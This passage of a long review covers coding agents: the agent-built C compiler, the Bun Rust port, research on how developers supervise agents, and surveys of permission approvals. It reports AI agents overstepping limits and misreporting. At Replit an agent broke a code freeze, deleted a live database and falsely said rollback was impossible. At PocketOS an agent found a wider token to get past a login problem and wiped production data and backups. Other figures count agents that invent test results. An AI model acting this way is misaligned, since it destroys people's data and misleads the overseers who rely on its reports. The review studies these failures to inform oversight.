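Three months before the port, Anthropic had tried a similar way of working without any old code to translate. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

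Carlini, who also works at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on the environment the agents worked in. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever one ended. No person or agent assigned tasks. Instead, each agent claimed a task by writing a file with the task's name to a shared folder, so that no other agent would start on it. The test program printed only a few lines, to save space in the context window. It also had a fast mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours running tests.

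At first, existing test collections for C compilers served as the oracle. Each agent could take a different failing test, and later a different open-source program to compile. Compiling the Linux kernel is one huge task, so the agents could no longer divide the work this way. All 16 ran into the same error, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this problem with GCC, an established C compiler. His new test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. Otherwise, the program narrowed the search by compiling some of them with GCC instead. With one faulty file among 1,000, halving the selection each time would find it in about ten rounds. Each agent could now look for a different error. Some files failed only in combination with another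 file, so he also had to search for such pairs.

The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites, but progress stalled near the end. New features and bug fixes often broke features that had worked, even after Carlini added stricter automatic checks. The agents never got the compiler to produce code small enough for an early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, so it calls GCC for that stage. The programs it compiles also run slower than those GCC compiles with all optimizations turned off. The comparison with GCC tested only whether the kernel worked, not how fast it ran.

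*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a review of the code by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed. Lattner argues that software design and long-term maintenance become more important when agents write the code. Carlini himself calls the code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's, and he is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves.

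Sumner's agents had less to invent because they could look up both the structure and the details in the Zig code. The two projects also differ in model and size, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the better result came from having an existing program.

### After the release

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that the port was in wide use, but doesn't show how well it worked.

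A better test came from Prisma, a database company that runs customers' programs on Bun. Bun's database connections had stopped working whenever Prisma paused and resumed a program. There was also a memory leak, which a user tested by running the same script on the old and new versions. Alexey Orlenko of Prisma, whom Sumner quotes, says the new version handled the failures perfectly. In Sumner's own measurements, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory after 2,000 builds of a small project in one process, and the new one used 609 MB. The new version in that comparison included later repairs to the port, so the change of language explains only part of the difference.

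The first stable release in Rust, Bun 1.4, appeared in August 2026. Sumner's release notes *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), published on 4 September, list at least ten regressions in 1.4.0. One made some network requests stop too early. The notes don't separate the port's errors from others, and 1.4 also added many new features, so 19 is only a lower limit for the port's regressions.

The best-known critic is Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. He has a stake, since his project lost a prominent user and a regular donor. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that let so many bugs through in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. This is a fair objection to any claim that the port is free of errors. But a port can be worthwhile if it is no worse than the original and the new compiler rules out some old errors. The tests are decent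 evidence that the port is no worse, but only for the behavior they exercise, and the regressions turned up in behavior they didn't.

Kelley also disputes how much of the improvement is due to Rust. Sumner attributes a 2% to 5% speed gain to a technique that optimizes code across languages, but Kelley says Zig had supported it all along. Kelley also says the work that made Bun's program file smaller had nothing to do with the port. Sumner's figures partly support him, since the port accounts for 6.8 MB of the 18 MB reduction on Linux. Kelley also asked how long the new version takes to compile, which Sumner doesn't mention in his account.

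AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering, citing the guide, the trial run and the way Sumner corrected the process. This answers the charge of carelessness well, but it doesn't address whether the tests covered enough. In the thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* on Ziggit, a forum for Zig programmers, a commenter complains that programmers rewriting Bun by hand would by now have code in the usual Rust style, whereas Bun's team still has to convert theirs. Sumner agrees that this work lies ahead, but he sees the resemblance to Zig as an advantage for now because his team already knows the code.

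Other teams will need similar conditions to repeat the port. Orosz names a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on the model. Even then, someone has to test the checks. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) compared the output of eleven automatic translation systems with the original C programs. All eleven had released faulty translations, and 86 of these had passed the systems' own checks. One system had recorded 90 successful checks with a tool that examines a program's possible runs, but none of those checks reached the statement it was supposed to test. To evaluate their own tests, the researchers made small deliberate changes to programs and looked at whether the tests detected them. A developer could do the same before trusting the tests for a port.

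## How experienced developers supervise agents: observations and interviews

Few developers have Sumner's budget or run 64 agents at a time. Several groups of researchers have observed or interviewed experienced developers to find out how they supervise agents on more ordinary tasks. Supervision here means all the work a person does around a delegated task, from planning it to correcting the result.

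The most detailed account comes from *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers observed 19 developers who regularly used coding agents and had at least three years of experience in professional development or graduate research. Each thought aloud while working for about 40 minutes on a task from their own project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or moving a blog to a different database. Afterward, each developer drew a diagram of how they supervise agents, showing the stages they considered distinct, with arrows for the steps they repeat.

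### From autopilots to coding agents

Park and colleagues compared the diagrams with a theory called supervisory control, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan had developed since the 1970s for machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. Once a machine carries out a process by itself, the person who used to operate it becomes its supervisor. Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five stages. For a pilot with an autopilot, they might look like this:

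- Plan: the pilot chooses a route and an altitude.
- Teach: the pilot enters them into the autopilot.
- Monitor: the pilot watches the instruments.
- Intervene: if something is wrong, the pilot changes the settings or takes the controls.
- Learn: after the flight, the pilot considers what to do differently next time.

A supervisor who intervenes by changing the settings is teaching the machine again, which forms a loop from intervening back to teaching. In a longer loop, the supervisor uses what they have learned to make the next plan.

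Coding agents don't fit this theory very well, because they work out for themselves how to do much of the task, whereas an autopilot follows the pilot's settings. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that Sheridan had in mind physical systems, whose correct state is clear. No instrument can show whether a CSV export contains what the accounts team wanted in the way that an altimeter shows whether a plane is too low.

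### One task in seven stages

Park and colleagues arrived at seven stages instead of five. The table shows the web shop's CSV export at each stage. The example is invented, but the stages and the loops between them come from the study.

| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Writes the specification and asks the agent to criticize it. The agent asks whether the date is that of the order or of the payment, and the developer adds a line. |
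| Monitor | Watches the agent search the code for a few minutes and reminds it, without stopping it, to use test products that carry tax. |
| Wait | Leaves the agent to its work and plans another task. |
| Review | Runs the tests, reads the diff, downloads a file and adds up one month. The sum is too high because partly refunded orders appear at their full price. |
| Teach | Tells the agent to subtract refunds from the total. |
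| Wait | Answers e-mails while the agent changes the code. |
| Review | Adds up the month again. The sum is right, but the column heading "Total" doesn't make clear that the amounts include tax. |
| Manual fix | Changes the heading by hand, which takes less time than writing a prompt. |
| Review | Downloads the file once more and accepts the change. |
| Update assets | Adds a line to AGENTS.md: revenue figures always exclude refunds. |

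The new line in AGENTS.md helps with the next plan. If the developer had seen the agent building the wrong thing altogether, they would have stopped it and gone back to the plan.

In Sheridan's theory, teaching is a separate stage, in which someone has to translate the plan into commands before the machine can start. A coding agent can act on a plan in ordinary language, so the plan also serves as the first instruction. One participant said "the planning itself was the teaching". Teaching remains a separate stage only when the developer corrects the agent after a review.

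The participants also distinguished waiting from monitoring, since they often left the agent alone. One used the time to plan and start another task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Sheridan counts checking the result as part of monitoring, but the participants treated it as a separate stage. One explained that a plan never includes everything they want. The agent guesses the rest, and the wrong guesses become apparent only in the finished work.

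In the new framework, Sheridan's last stage, learning, means updating files such as AGENTS.md and the project's documentation. The participants didn't do this after every task. They presumably still learned something themselves, but the framework has no stage for that.

Park and colleagues explained Sheridan's five stages before the participants drew their diagrams, which may have led some participants to think in similar stages. The framework's differences from his theory are therefore more convincing than its similarities. The researchers built a first version of the framework from eight sessions and compared it with each of the other eleven, which led them to remove one stage and add one loop. They found no new stages in later sessions. This is decent evidence that the framework covers tasks of about 40 minutes, though not projects that last for weeks.

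### Planning more, delegating checks and writing things down

In the second part of the study, the researchers looked for the seven stages in Reddit discussions. They collected 41,757 posts from three developer forums, from mid-May to mid-August 2026. A language model marked passages about supervision, and the researchers analyzed the 102 threads with the most such passages, which contained 12,912 comments. This selection favors long discussions among people who like to talk about their setups. In the 30 threads the researchers read first, they found 366 passages about reviewing and 73 about monitoring, but people may write most about what annoys them, so the counts don't measure how they spend their time.

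Developers had to do three things at several stages of the work. They had to keep the agent focused on what they intended, because agents changed the criteria along the way or built things nobody had asked for. One developer wrote that over a long series of corrections, an agent "starts building on its own previous assumptions". Developers also had to enforce quality, since working code could still be repetitive or full of unnecessary precautions. Finally, they had to keep understanding a program they were no longer writing themselves, so some read the code as the agent produced it, and one still wrote the difficult architectural parts by hand.

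Many developers tried to reduce this work by putting more effort into the plan. Some had the agent interview them about a feature until nothing was unclear. Others had two models write competing plans and criticize each other's. One developer wrote a "change contract" before each task, listing the files the agent could change, what it must not touch and the expected behavior. Another defined "done" in one line, so that anything else the agent might do was out of bounds. One developer said that agents with a good plan could run for days without interruption.

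The developers also delegated checks to other agents. Some used models from different companies as reviewers because each model misses different problems. One developer ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity after finding that a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice.

For some checks, they used hooks, small programs that run automatically at certain points in the agent's work. Hooks run even if the agent neglects a written instruction, which can happen as its context window fills up. One hook ran the most relevant test after every edit, so the agent received the error message before it could build on the mistake.

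Developers did some work themselves because delegating it would have taken more effort, including small edits that take longer to describe than to make. One developer also occasionally rewrote a risky function without the agent, to keep an overview of the system.

The third strategy was to turn repeated corrections into something reusable. One developer had the agent record its mistakes in a file called MISTAKES.md. Another, tired of writing the same review comments, built a program that checks for the problem before each commit. Developers also kept notes for themselves, for example on what a feature should do or where they had left off. Testing whether written advice improves an agent's results would require experiments like those on incomplete task descriptions.

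Nobody has measured which of these strategies leads to better software. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing, for instance, whether more planning reduces later corrections. The developer whose agents ran for days reported an impression, and no outsider examined the code.

Adoption by experienced developers does not guarantee that a practice works. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, cite a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly when allowed to use AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

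### Difficulties and shortcuts

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe how 17 developers supervised agents a year before the Reddit discussions. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The three researchers worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers. They found four forms of oversight, each with its own difficulties:

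| Form of oversight | Examples | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control, before the task | choosing settings, forbidding certain actions, writing an instruction file | Developers feel they have little control and don't know enough about how the agent works or where their data goes. |
| Co-planning | drafting a plan with the agent, splitting up the task, writing part of the code as a guide | It is hard to know how much detail the agent needs and to put an idea into words. |
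| Real-time monitoring | reading the agent's reasoning, pausing or stopping it | The agent's stated reasons can be wrong, and redirecting it midway is unreliable. |
| Post hoc review | reading the diff, running tests, correcting errors | Code written by someone else takes longer to understand, and every correction calls for another review. |

The researchers asked what developers do before, during and after a run, so their questions partly determined the order of the four forms.

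Most of the developers read the agent's reasoning during a run only when something prompted them to. They noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers read so little because the tasks were small. On production software, a run typically took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, which left little to watch. One developer had found that correcting an agent rarely fixed the problem, so he stopped the run, rewrote the prompt and started again.

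Monitoring was more prominent at KAIST, possibly because people watch the screen more than usual when they think aloud in front of researchers. Another possible reason is that the tasks took the agents longer.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues more generally for watching less, because a supervisor who follows every step of an automated process loses much of the benefit of automating it. The paper cites the management writer Peter Drucker, who held that a manager should set goals and limits for a complex task, leave the employee alone and assess the result. The developers who planned, waited and reviewed worked in much the same way. However, an agent's restatement of a task is weaker evidence that it has understood than a manager can get by talking to an employee. One question in the survey by Wu and colleagues is how often developers step in.

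Developers who watch an agent less depend more on reviewing its work, and the Microsoft interviews revealed four shortcuts in review. Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. This saves a lot of reading, but the work can be wrong even when the agent follows its plan exactly. In the web shop, for example, the plan itself named the wrong field.

Other developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that test results were easier to review than code. Another thought that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. Those conditions are hard to meet. The port of Bun had regressions even though it passed every test, and tests written by the agent are even weaker evidence.

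A third shortcut was to skim function names, the agent's summary or its data flow diagram. This can reveal a missing component but is unlikely to reveal an error such as a wrong tax rule. Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more when they agreed, although two agents can share a misconception.

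Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This seems fair, given how much code agents produce, but the interviews don't show how many errors got through. Some developers adjusted their effort to the risk. One approved every line of serious software because his colleagues make decisions that rely on his knowing exactly how it works. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes she needed only for a demonstration.

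### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is more reassuring. Its "vibe" refers to vibe coding, where people trust the AI instead of carefully reviewing its code. Between August and October 2025, the researchers observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience.

All 13 developers controlled the design, the implementation or both. Of the 11 whose tasks involved some design, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Nine of the 13 reviewed every change. When they found something wrong, five prompted the agent again and four edited the code by hand. One developer who prompted again wanted to keep everything in the chat so that the agent would have it as context for later work, while one who edited by hand wanted to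 avoid having to explain everything again later.

Three developers with unfamiliar tasks instead stated the requirements and let the agent lead. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's behavior closely and skeptically. Two of them, for example, refused to let the agent install certain software packages. A fourth developer, whose task was also unfamiliar, did the programming himself and had the agent explain the existing code.

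The claim that professionals don't vibe therefore holds best for tasks they know well. The three developers were more careful than those at Microsoft who trusted the agent, but watching a program's behavior can still miss errors. It would catch a wrong total in an export, but probably not that anyone with the link can download the file.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey is also limited because they deliberately sought people with a positive view of AI. They wrote to 4,141 GitHub users who had taken an interest in AI projects. Only 249 responded, and 99 answers were usable. Developers who tried agents and gave up are probably rare in this group, and beginners were excluded by design. Even these enthusiasts said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time on average.

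### Who should decide and who should check

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked more directly about the division of work. They first read what four well-known programmers had written in 2025 about working with agents. All four considered themselves fully responsible for the outcome, however much of the work they delegated. In August and September 2026, the researchers then surveyed 242 people, 171 of whom used coding agents at least monthly, and asked who should do each of 19 activities. These are some of the agent users' answers:

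| Activity | Only or mainly the human | Both about equally | Only or mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
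| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Writing the code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Mechanical cleanup | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

The four programmers in 2025 had treated judging which information matters and splitting up the work as human tasks. The survey's respondents saw these tasks as shared between people and agents, a difference Ververs and colleagues attribute to improvements in the agents. The respondents still wanted to set the criteria and make the final decision themselves.

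The answers about reviewing are harder to reconcile with this. If 86% want a person to make the final decision and 36% want the agent to do most or all of the reviewing, at least a fifth must want both. They would then be making the decision based largely on a review they hadn't done. One respondent feared being in this position, signing a contract "where the machine says it works". People who didn't use agents were more cautious, and 51% of them wanted reviewing to be mainly or entirely human.

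Ververs and colleagues also asked people to choose between two ways of working. In one, the agent works alone and the person judges the result. In the other, the person and the agent solve the task together, which takes continuous attention but leaves the person with a good grasp of the result. About a third of the agent users preferred working together on a familiar task whose result is easy to check, compared with 78% for an unfamiliar or subtle task.

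These answers are about ideals, and actual practice may differ. The sample also isn't representative, because the researchers advertised the survey on LinkedIn and through their own networks, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. But the German respondents' views on the 19 activities were close to everyone else's, so their large share of the sample probably didn't distort the results much.

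When respondents described in their own words how they would work with an agent, they most often mentioned asking it questions. One respondent had the agent build a prototype and then asked questions about it until they understood the code. This would be a good alternative to trusting the agent in areas the developer doesn't know well, as long as the agent looks up the answers instead of guessing.

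## When developers step in and which actions they approve: the Replit deletion and a survey of 203 developers

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it not to change anything. The user, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was trying out Replit, a platform where people describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and publishes it. Lemkin posted about the experiment as it happened, so the order of events is fairly clear, though nearly all of the account comes from him.

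### The deletion at Replit

Lemkin had a prototype within hours and remained enthusiastic for about a week. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that on 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with made-up data and false reports. He had also declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran commands that erased the production database, which held the live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the database contained records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

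Replit has a rollback function that returns a project to an earlier state. The agent told Lemkin that this function didn't cover databases and that all earlier versions were gone. Both statements were false. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr later wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups and rollbacks. The agent's answer was therefore probably a guess, worded as if it had checked. If Lemkin had believed it and started over from nothing, the loss could have become permanent. He told Fortune that what he has since learned would not have prevented the deletion, but that he would have challenged the agent's account of it.

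The agent also produced a confession, saying it had panicked when its queries returned no results. News reports quoted this widely, but it is poor evidence of the cause of the deletion. An agent's account of its own actions can also be a guess, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

On 20 July, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that users of such products had no way to enforce a freeze.

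Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced three changes: separate databases for development and production, a better rollback function, and a mode in which the agent only plans. The database separation was initially in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy.

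### Why an instruction is not a permission setting

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the context window, one of many inputs that affected the model's next command. It made a destructive command less likely, but no part of the system checked commands against it, so when the model wrote a destructive command, the software ran it.

A permission setting takes effect later, after the model has written a command. Suppose the agent in the web shop signs in to the production database with an account that can read orders but not change them. If the model writes a command to delete the orders, the database rejects the command and returns an error message, whether the model misunderstood the task, overlooked the instruction or had lost the instruction from its context window.

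Separate databases with a read-only account for production would have stopped the deletion at Replit. A request for approval might have stopped it, if Lemkin had read the command and understood what it would do. A planning mode helps only if the software takes away the tools for making changes, because the model can ignore an instruction to plan.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents had damaged or leaked files or could have done so. In 56 of them, the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction. The agent ignored the instruction in 38 of these 56 reports, and the instruction had dropped out of the context window in 28 (some reports involved both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its input.

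The reports also suggest that agents sometimes make false statements like the one about the rollback. In the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm, and 11% gave a false account, for example by inventing test results or steps for recovering the data. Of the cases where a report showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent damage. These figures don't show how often agents cause harm, and they probably overstate how severe it usually is, because few people publicly report a file they quickly restored.

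### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-documented similar case of 2026, at PocketOS, shows how an agent can get around an existing separation. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, on 24 April the Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.

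When the agent had a problem with its login details, it searched the local files for another way in. It found a token, a kind of password for programs, for the company's hosting provider, Railway. Nobody at PocketOS had realized how much this token allowed. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the production database and its recent backups. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes that the deletion took one request and nine seconds.

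Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* says the company eventually got its data back. It also urges some caution about the details, because part of the account comes from the agent's own explanation. Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway later added a delay to deletions.

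Crane blamed the systems around the agent more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the data, and the token worked across environments. Crane's assessment seems fair, because a token limited to staging, a waiting period before deletion, or a backup the token couldn't reach would have been enough to prevent the loss or make it easy to repair.

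### Why developers interrupt their agents

Neither Lemkin nor Crane stopped the agent in time. To find out when developers do step in, Wu and colleagues surveyed people who use coding agents, over five weeks in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants. Participants could receive $6. Such surveys attract people who click through quickly, and now also bots, so the researchers discarded most of the submissions:

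| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | | 583 |
| Incomplete answers, failed attention checks, duplicates, self-declared bots and similar problems | 122 | 461 |
| Answers that came too fast | 251 | 210 |
| Suspicious answers, after a manual review | 7 | 203 |

The time limit had by far the largest effect. The researchers saw a fast group and a slow group among the responses from social media and referrals, and set the limit at 13 minutes, where a response was equally likely to belong to either. This may have removed some people who read quickly. All the Prolific responses were slow enough, and their main results pointed in the same direction as those from social media and referrals, so the limit probably didn't create those results. One of the seven responses that failed the manual review included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:".

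About 64% of the remaining respondents lived in the United States, half used agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code. The sample isn't representative of all developers, and the answers describe what people believe they do.

These were some of the reasons respondents gave for intervening:

| Reason for intervening | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction | 65% |
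| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

Developers thus step in mostly because the agent is building the wrong thing. Dangerous commands may be less common, or developers may notice them less often, but the survey data don't show which.

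Of the respondents, 65% wanted an agent to check in with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. Past problems with agents seem to influence these preferences. Among respondents who had intervened because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted it to ask about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who had intervened because a run took too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when a run exceeded the expected time or cost, compared with 20% of the others. Wu and colleagues found no such link for risky commands.

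How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on the developer than on the kind of work. Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for only 2%. The rest would include cases where a developer trusts an agent with tests but not with planning. One developer may let an agent work freely while a colleague on the same team requires it to ask permission for everything.

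### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers approving an action have to predict its effect instead of examining a result, as they would when reviewing code. That effect may never show up in the code. For example, the diff can look fine even if the agent reads a file of passwords or deletes a folder outside the project.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who did so often or very often ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other external services. Altogether, 64% often approved at least one type this way.

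The survey did not find clear evidence that developers who review code carefully are also more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.383). If the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 38% of such surveys.

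The odds of approving without close review were 23% lower among the careful reviewers, but the uncertainty range runs from 59% lower to 42% higher, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Careful code review doesn't guarantee careful approval, since well over half of the careful reviewers had a habit of approving without close review.

Approving a request without close review isn't always a mistake. A request to list the files in a folder needs little scrutiny, and some respondents may have had such actions in mind. But the 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other respondents did. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests that still needed approval.

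One review habit, inspecting diffs, was associated with more care. Developers who did it were less likely to let through four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Approval requests often don't, as in Zhong and colleagues' example of a command that runs a script called `setup.py`. The prompt shows a routine-looking line, but the effect depends on the script's contents.

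The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends a few questions for such moments, including which files, account or machine the command touches, whether the operation is reversible, and whether a read-only command would provide the same information. A developer who can't answer them from the prompt can refuse and ask the agent for a safer alternative. Asking these questions is sensible for a handful of requests a day but hard to keep up for hundreds.

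### Why knowing about incidents doesn't explain the habit

Of the 147 survey respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review. Surprisingly, the share was lower, at 43%, among the 46 who knew of none.

People who use agents a great deal probably hear more about incidents and also face more requests, which they then approve more quickly. The association therefore doesn't show that hearing about the Replit deletion makes developers careless. Most of it remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents and how they were recruited. But they had no data on how many requests each person received, and other unmeasured factors, such as workload or the type of task, could also contribute.

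Approval habits could also affect awareness. The question covered worrying practices, such as agent-written code that contains passwords, and developers who approve actions hastily may see more of these in their own projects. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether the awareness or the habit came first. To test whether knowing about incidents changes behavior, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group about them and compare what the two halves approve afterward.

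The result still casts doubt on warnings as a solution. Developers who were more concerned about risks didn't make greater use of safeguards either, although they were more likely to remove sensitive details from their prompts.

### What changes with experience

Usage records show what people did, without relying on their memory as surveys do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed Claude Code sessions of users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%.

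More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

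Anthropic interprets this as growing skill. In its view, beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that people can oversee agents without approving every action, and it advises against rules that would require such approval.

The same records are also consistent with users growing complacent. The Decoder, a news site about AI, emphasized that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. These users let more than nine out of ten turns run to the end. Some of the additional interruptions would occur even if users weren't paying closer attention, because a user who has switched off the prompts can't refuse a step and has to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic mentions two other explanations: experienced users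 may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and new users start with manual approval because it was the default.

Deciding between the readings requires knowing how many errors users missed, but a record of interruptions contains only the errors they noticed. A later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), comes closer to measuring missed errors. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run, but the testers didn't know that the study was measuring how they responded to that prompt.

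Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check by a language model, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is fairly strong evidence that people stop reading prompts within a session, but weaker evidence about what happens over months of use. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may read prompts more carefully in their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to justify making auto mode the default in August 2026, which is a reason to wait for an independent replication.

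In ordinary use, according to the same source, people approve 97% of permission prompts. This proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them, so they evidently do exercise judgment when they see something they can judge. The records are therefore consistent with developers getting better at steering the work while getting worse at checking individual commands.

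### When a look is worth the time

A developer who has stopped approving each step still has to decide when to look in on the agent. The following rule is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies. Looking pays, on average, if

p × d × (L − E) > c

Here p is the chance that the agent is off course, and d is the chance that a developer who looks will notice if it is. L is the cost of discovering the problem late, E is the cost of discovering it early, and c is the cost of looking. If the developer doesn't look, the expected cost is p × L. Looking adds c, but with probability p × d it replaces L with E.

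Suppose the web shop's agent is halfway through the CSV export, and there is a 20% chance that it has made a mistake. Correcting the mistake would take 20 minutes now or 100 minutes once the export is finished, so catching it now would save 80 minutes. Checking the agent's work takes 5 minutes.

- If the developer is sure to notice a problem (d = 1), looking saves 0.2 × 1 × 80 = 16 minutes on average and is clearly worth 5.
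- If the developer notices only one problem in four (d = 0.25), looking saves 0.2 × 0.25 × 80 = 4 minutes and isn't worth 5.

The break-even value of d is about 0.31. The two cases differ only in the developer's ability to spot the problem. Someone who doesn't know that `subtotal` excludes tax could watch the agent for an hour and learn nothing useful.

Making problems easier to notice can therefore be better than looking more often. The developer could have the agent export a single order whose total they know, which takes a minute to check and would expose a wrong tax rule. The plan is also worth checking, because it appears before most of the work and people evidently read it.

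The rule leaves out the time wasted by stopping an agent that was on course and the understanding of the code that developers gain by reading along. It also treats d as fixed. If people notice less after 50 prompts than after five, each additional check lowers the value of the others.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The rule uses averages, which are a poor guide when a single event can ruin a company. In another invented example, any one action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting the web shop's production data, and there is no backup. Rebuilding the data would take 1,000 hours, while reading a prompt takes 10 seconds.

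Reading a prompt with perfect attention would save 36 seconds on average (1,000 hours divided by 100,000). At the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, it saves about 5 seconds, so the rule says not to bother. But Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, as Anthropic reports, and at 20 actions an hour this comes to around 20,000 actions in 50 weeks. The chance of losing the data within that time is then

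1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 18%

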